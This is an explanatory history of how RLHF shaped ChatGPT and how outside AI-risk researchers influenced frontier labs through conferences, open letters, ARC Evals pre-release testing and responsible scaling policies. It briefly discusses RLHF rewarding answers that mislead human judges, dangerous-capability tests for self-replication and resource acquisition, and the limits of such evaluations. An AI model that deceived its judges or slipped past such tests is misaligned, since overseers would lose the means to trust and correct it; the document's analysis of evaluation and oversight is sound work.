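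As evidence, Christiano cited two models that OpenAI had trained differently, text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. He had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. One reader had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, but noticed a clear improvement in ChatGPT on the day it came out.

The comparison between these models is inconclusive. Readers of Christiano's post pointed out that OpenAI might have used different data or made other improvements for the second model. OpenAI had also used human judgement to train the first, by training it on the model outputs that reviewers had rated highest. The first model therefore shows what a company could do without the final stage of RLHF, but not without the years of research on human feedback.

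Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He exaggerated, because the underlying model had also improved a good deal. His argument about who knew how to use RLHF was stronger. He said the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving, who worked on it, had also come from OpenAI.

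Christiano thought OpenAI would have developed RLHF without him, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if alignment researchers had warned him that it would remove an obstacle to commercial products. They disagreed partly about which counterfactual to consider. Christiano's argument works if we remove only his own research, but much less well if we remove everyone who took up RLHF because of alignment research.

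In February 2023 Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and alarmed users with its outbursts, was a natural experiment. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". Ngo also uses Sydney as evidence. But Habryka was relying on another writer's guess about the training. A reader replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not. A single badly made product is weak evidence of how well the best alternative to RLHF would have worked.

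LaMDA is a better comparison. Google's researchers described it in early 2022, and had built a capable conversational model without RLHF. Google did not offer it to the general public that year, but it was technically possible without ChatGPT's success. Character.AI, founded by former Google researchers, opened its chatbot to the public two months before ChatGPT. One of Christiano's readers thought the chatbot relied mainly on prompts and training on role-play, but could not rule out RLHF.

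If GPT-3 had existed but nobody had developed RLHF for language models, a popular chatbot would probably still have come within a year of ChatGPT's release, though it would have been less reliable. Habryka thought earlier chatbots had failed mostly because companies could not stop them from saying controversial things, and that training by imitation would have made this harder to prevent. A cautious company might have waited longer, so the delay would have depended as much on executives' willingness to take risks as on research.

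The delay could have been longer if the field had not helped scale up language models. Christiano thought the strongest case for harm concerned safety-minded people who trained language models, rather than those who developed RLHF. According to Hao, after GPT-3 Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their chips for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders also showed little interest. Both companies were slow to act even after OpenAI had shown what a large model could do, so they might have been slower still without GPT-3.

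But not everyone who scaled up language models came from the field. Google had invented the transformer, and Radford had used it for GPT-1 before Amodei began working with him. Without Amodei, OpenAI might have built something like GPT-3, and then a popular chatbot, a year or so later. If the field had never existed, OpenAI might not have existed in the same form, and the delay could have been several years. These are guesses, but they suggest that the field's work on larger models affected when the first good chatbot arrived more than RLHF did.

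The two men also estimated how far ChatGPT had brought AGI forward. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, counting the extra investment and a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. Christiano thought his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought AGI forward by perhaps a few days. A chatbot could arrive a year earlier and bring AGI forward by much less than a year, because chip factories and most researchers would have carried on either way.

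### What the labs gained in safety

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on most of OpenAI's tests. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks that required it to use only the information provided, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a test designed to catch common falsehoods. Customers wanted these safety improvements too.

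The results on harm were weaker. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better than GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text, it produced much more. Its answers were no less biased. The model trained only by imitation was the least toxic, but its answers were often less coherent and people liked them least.

OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT would usually follow a harmful instruction, and called this perhaps its greatest limitation. Developers could use the same method to train refusals, and OpenAI planned to do so, but this experiment improved GPT-3's usefulness much more than its restraint.

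RLHF can also reward bad answers, because it rewards what people approve of and people can't always tell that an answer is bad. In one harmless case, someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball, although the pumpkin would probably explode. The researchers suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. RLHF's weakness matters more as models improve, because a model that can mislead experts about its work would be far more dangerous.

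Christiano knew about this problem and regarded RLHF as a first step. Researchers could next try debate, or use AI to help people check work that was too hard for them to judge alone, but they would first have to solve the practical problems of human feedback. He also argued that RLHF lets researchers create realistic examples of models that deceive their judges, so that they can study the danger before it becomes serious.

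Those next steps took much longer than Christiano expected. He had hoped debate and similar methods would start to give interesting results with fairly small models, but later said he had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. He called this delay the most convincing argument against the value of his work, because researchers could have waited for other people to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research of this kind, and says neither made much progress. Instead, the labs increasingly used AI models to judge other models.

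*Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* takes a similar view of the method, saying that it "offers new capabilities but faces many old problems". It calls for companies to disclose more about how they use RLHF, so that outsiders can look for signs of risk. Still, alignment researchers had once worried that somebody would have to write human values into a formula. RLHF gave them a workable alternative for ordinary tasks and a way to change a model's behaviour when they found a fault. That was valuable for safety, even if it fell far short of making a superhuman system safe.

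### Evidence that could separate the two effects

A lab could measure much of this by training three copies of one large language model differently. It would train the first only to imitate good conversations, the second with RLHF that rewarded helpfulness, and the third with RLHF that also rewarded refusing dangerous requests. It would then offer all three to the public through the same website, without telling users which copy they had. If nearly as many people came back to the first copy as to the other two, Christiano would be right that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. If the third copy was much safer than the second but no more popular, the lab could not explain the gain in safety as product development.

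OpenAI's InstructGPT study came fairly close to this, but paid contractors judged the answers, and the researchers did not train a separate version to refuse. OpenAI has better information about demand in its customer records. By late 2022, customers could choose between several versions of GPT-3, and the records would show how many moved to the RLHF models and whether they spent more.

To estimate the delay, historians would also need to know when companies with few ties to the field first paid people to compare chatbot answers, and where they got the idea. If Google or Meta were already doing this before InstructGPT, RLHF was probably coming soon anyway. If they started only after OpenAI published its results, or if they hired former OpenAI staff to do it, Habryka's case would be much stronger.

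## What researchers outside the labs could see and change

In 2022 about four-fifths of technical AI-risk researchers worked outside DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They could not vote on a lab's decisions or threaten to resign, and they rarely saw a model before the lab's customers did. In 2015 they could do little more than invite lab leaders to talk in private. By the end of 2023 some had campaigned publicly for the labs to stop, and one small team had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release.

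### Private talks in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the Cambridge research centre CRASSH. FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists at least ten participants from Google, including four from DeepMind: its three founders and the researcher Laurent Orseau. They spent four days with people such as Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI.

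The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) explains that the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. This let Demis Hassabis or Google's top lawyer discuss worries that might have embarrassed the company, but it also meant the researchers could not publicly hold them to what they said.

The conference also led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its more than 70 early signatories included DeepMind's founders and about six other people from Google, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want. They did not ask any company to slow down, open its models to outsiders or give up a product,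 and they did not mention extinction. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, also signed, and he later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the person feared a catastrophe. There is no public sign that Google or DeepMind changed any plan because of the letter.

Elon Musk's money had a more definite result. Later that month he promised FLI $10 million for research (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). FLI planned to spend about $6 million of it on a first round of grants, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because it thought too many good proposals would otherwise miss out. FLI then funded 37 projects, at an average of about $194,000 each. Musk's share of the round came to $2 million a year, roughly what OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever in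 2016.

FLI's programme was the first large one for outside researchers, and Open Philanthropy described it as the first formal call for research proposals in the field. Open Philanthropy wanted it to draw in ordinary academics, but noticed that the winning projects included rather little work on deep learning, the method behind DeepMind's main results and the kind of AI the labs were building. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason some strong teams from leading institutions had withdrawn.

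Some of the money still went to people who later worked at a lab, including Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's early research on RLHF, and Long Ouyang, the first author of its InstructGPT study. The grants may have helped keep them in the field. But Christiano was already blogging about AI as a doctoral student, and Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found funding elsewhere.

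### The Asilomar principles

More of the people who ran the labs came to FLI's second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists among the attendees DeepMind's three founders, Larry Page of Google, and Sam Altman, Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Christiano from OpenAI. Amodei and Jan Leike, who was then moving from FHI to DeepMind, joined Eliezer Yudkowsky on a panel about what could go wrong with AGI. Musk, who had helped found DeepMind's rival OpenAI 13 months earlier, was on another panel with Hassabis.

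Holden Karnofsky, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley also attended the Asilomar conference. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, four of its six members had been at Asilomar: Altman himself, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. The conference gave people from the field access to the people who ran the labs, but years of acquaintance did not make the board's dispute with Altman any easier to settle.

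The participants spent part of the conference agreeing on principles for AI research. The organisers had drawn up a list from existing reports and revised it after surveying the guests. Small groups then discussed each principle, and the organisers polled everybody on the competing versions. They kept the 23 principles that each had the support of at least 90% of the participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Slightly more than a tenth of the participants could therefore defeat any proposal. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI together had sent roughly that many people, so a principle that would have seriously harmed the labs' interests had little chance of being adopted.

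The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. The principle closest to the field's main worry was that "teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". But the conference participants did not write those standards, choose anyone to check that labs followed them or agree on what should happen to a lab that cut corners.

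People could also support a principle without sharing the fear behind it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that researchers should not assume any upper limit on what AI could do. But he said he worried much more about job losses and terrorists than about superhuman machines, and thought talk of such machines might distract people from those dangers.

Leaders of AI labs agreed to the Asilomar principles, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, and a California resolution listed on LegiScan recites them. If the principles changed anything inside the labs, it was most likely OpenAI's Charter, which promised 15 months later to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI. That promise went further than the corresponding principle, and several of OpenAI's leaders had been at Asilomar. But the founders had worried about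 a race since 2015, so they might have written it anyway. When a rumour about Claude reached OpenAI in 2022, the company hurried to release ChatGPT instead of cooperating with Anthropic.

### Two public appeals in 2023

FLI and MIRI both began to put public pressure on the frontier labs in 2023. FLI's pause letter, dated 22 March, appeared shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a halt if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

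Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported. He had a point, because a lab cannot know exactly how powerful a model will be until it has trained it, and nobody had agreed on how to measure power. A limit on the computing used for a training run would have been easier to check.

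No frontier lab announced a pause in response to FLI's call for one. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If that was true, OpenAI did much of what FLI wanted for its own reasons, and FLI's influence on its training was close to zero. Google announced the same month that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and it continued that training.

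Musk's conduct also hurt the campaign. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter's date. Fortune (2023) reported in July that he had launched it, with the stated aims of understanding the universe and preventing human extinction. He may have decided that he could not stop the race and might as well join it, but opponents could just as easily suspect that he wanted time to catch up.

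On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed, as did Shane Legg and Sutskever. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

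The organisers hoped to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Knowledge is common when everybody has it and knows that everybody else does too. Before the statement came out on 30 May, an official who worried about extinction might have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. Afterwards she could point to the heads of all three labs, and her colleagues would know whom she meant. Eight days after the statement, the British government announced a summit on AI safety. Officials must have begun planning it before the statement, but the statement made the subject easier to defend.

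| Text | What the signatories wanted | Support from the heads of frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | DeepMind's founders signed |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Agreement on 23 broad aims, including cooperation on safety | Leaders of AI labs agreed |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of systems beyond GPT-4 for six months | None of the three signed |
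| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | All three signed |

The lab leaders supported the three texts that did not affect their plans and refused to support the pause letter, which would have interrupted them. Four texts are a small sample, and the way the pause letter was drafted gave the leaders a respectable reason to refuse, but sceptics of the field's influence would have predicted this pattern.

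### What ARC Evals could test

ARC Evals, one group of outsiders, avoided the argument about speed. It was a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led the team, which later became independent as METR. On its old home page, ARC Evals said its job was to assess accurately whether the newest systems could cause a catastrophe, rather than to argue for faster or slower progress. It named Anthropic and OpenAI as partners, but not DeepMind.

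OpenAI and Anthropic let ARC Evals (now METR) test GPT-4 and Claude before releasing them. ARC Evals tested whether the models could operate without human help, obtain money or computing power, and make copies of themselves. It published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* on 17 March 2023, three days after both models came out. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card that the versions ARC Evals tested were ineffective at copying themselves and surviving on their own.

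ARC Evals had much less access to GPT-4 than OpenAI's staff had. It worked with early versions rather than the released one, and it could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the task in question. A model may have an ability that it shows only after fine-tuning. Anyone who stole the model could fine-tune it, and so could customers if OpenAI later sold fine-tuning as a service.

Suppose a tester starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is dangerous. Her test never raises a false alarm, but with limited access it detects only 60% of dangerous models. If she finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

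(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) = 2.1%

With fine-tuning and more time, the test might detect 95% of dangerous models, and a reassuring result would then lower the chance that the model was dangerous to 0.3%. These figures are invented, but they show why ARC Evals learned less from a reassuring result than it could have. An alarming result would have been much stronger evidence, because a model that succeeds at a task has shown it can do it.

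ARC Evals later described the limits of its own methods. It built four simple agents from language models and tried them on 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. The team concluded that these results could not rule out dangerous agents in the near future. It also said the tests gave little assurance about a next generation trained with about 100 times as much effective computing (a measure that combines more chips with better methods), unless someone also tested that generation during training.

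ARC Evals is not known to have had any right to delay a release. It could report a danger to OpenAI, which would then decide what to do. If OpenAI had ignored a warning, the team could have considered going public, but it might then have lost access to later models. Even a warning that OpenAI heeded might have come too late for some users, since Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing five weeks before the official launch. The results were reassuring, so nobody found out how OpenAI would have responded to bad ones.

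The arrangement also had some value for the labs. OpenAI could tell the public that independent experts had looked for extreme dangers. In the system card, which few customers read, OpenAI stated that taking part did not mean endorsing its release plans.

Testers were still short of time in 2025. According to a METR page preserved on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model that February. A team can find an obvious danger in a week, but it can hardly investigate an ambiguous result in that time.

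### The idea of a responsible scaling policy

ARC Evals lacked power over the labs, so it asked them to commit in advance to responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies how capable a model a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it should stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improve. The developer makes this promise before it knows the test results, when agreeing is easiest. If a test later goes badly, its staff and the public can compare what it does with what it promised.

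Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It defined several AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stronger safeguards required at each level. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) concentrated on catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promised to test its models every time their effective computing grew fourfold, even in the middle of training, as ARC Evals had demanded. A model with 100 times the effective computing of its predecessor would therefore be tested three times on the way.

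The most important promise was to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever Anthropic could not comply with the safety procedures for a model's level. The company made this promise in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote for the British government. No frontier lab had made such a promise about its own models before.

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired its policy, and called the team's expertise "instrumental" in designing its tests. This is the clearest evidence from the period that people outside a lab changed its rules, because Anthropic credited ARC Evals with specific ideas rather than just thanking it out of politeness. These outsiders had close ties to Anthropic, though. Christiano became one of its first trustees that same month, and Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, was married to its president. Anthropic's founders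 would probably have written some rules about dangerous models without ARC Evals, but perhaps later or without a stated condition for stopping.

People in the field disagreed about whether responsible scaling policies were progress. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from October 2023, criticizes pause campaigners for leaving their proposal vague and recommends scaling policies because they specify when a lab should stop and under what conditions it can continue. Someone who thought the labs were already taking unacceptable risks could reply that these policies let each company decide how much risk was acceptable and keep developing AI in the meantime.

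METR became more guarded about responsible scaling policies. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* preserves the September 2023 text, in which the team called these policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In the corresponding passage on its own page, METR now says that widespread adoption of good policies would reduce the risk significantly, but that voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain it.

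### Testing promises at Bletchley

The British government helped spread the idea beyond Anthropic. Before its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, it asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. It also listed "responsible capability scaling" first among its recommended practices. Within about two months, an idea from a small non-profit had become something a government expected of the whole industry. At the summit, Anthropic said that the Alignment Research Center had been the first to suggest such policies.

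Governments and companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed at Bletchley that governments should help test the most capable new models before and after release. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and both hired AI-risk researchers. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the British institute, and Christiano became head of safety at the American one.

The promises were voluntary, and the companies kept them unevenly at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only one of the three labs to have given the British institute any access before a release. Anthropic and OpenAI provided models for such tests later that year. A government institute can do things that ARC Evals could not, such as use secret information about weapons, and it is harder for a company to ignore. But the agreement gave the governments no power to block a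 model, which would have required new laws.

AI-risk researchers influenced the Bletchley promises more than most decisions inside the labs, because they supplied the central idea and much of the expertise. They had less influence on the companies' willingness to agree. By November 2023 the companies expected governments to regulate AI in some form, and voluntary testing was an easy concession.

### Promises and access after 2023

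Anthropic's policy did affect how it released a later model. In May 2025, as the policy required, the company applied its next level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4, without announcing a pause, because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that month, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

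Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, after 29 months. Semafor reported that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It is not known to have stopped training a model because of the original pledge.

A reviewer had already doubted the promise in the discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, arguing that the policy had never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic's presentation had misled people in AI safety about this. The reviewer also did not expect Anthropic to pause while it lacked sufficient safeguards. The revision supports that prediction, but it does not show what the original wording required.

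Anthropic's reasoning, familiar from earlier debates in the field, is that if a careful lab stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead. But the exception applies in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to skip precautions. ARC Evals had wanted labs to promise in advance so that they could not decide under that pressure. A company that can rewrite its promise can still decide under pressure, if it is willing to do so in public.

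Seven months later, in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that labs should have third-party evaluators working inside them, and committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

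Evaluators inside a company could follow a model through training instead of receiving an early version shortly before the launch. They could also see whether managers acted on their warnings, which ARC Evals could not easily do in 2023. Their power to change a decision would depend on the terms they worked under, which Amodei and Altman would still have to honour. An evaluator who may publish her findings without the company's approval at least gives it a reason not to ignore her, and one whose approval the company needs for a release can block that release.
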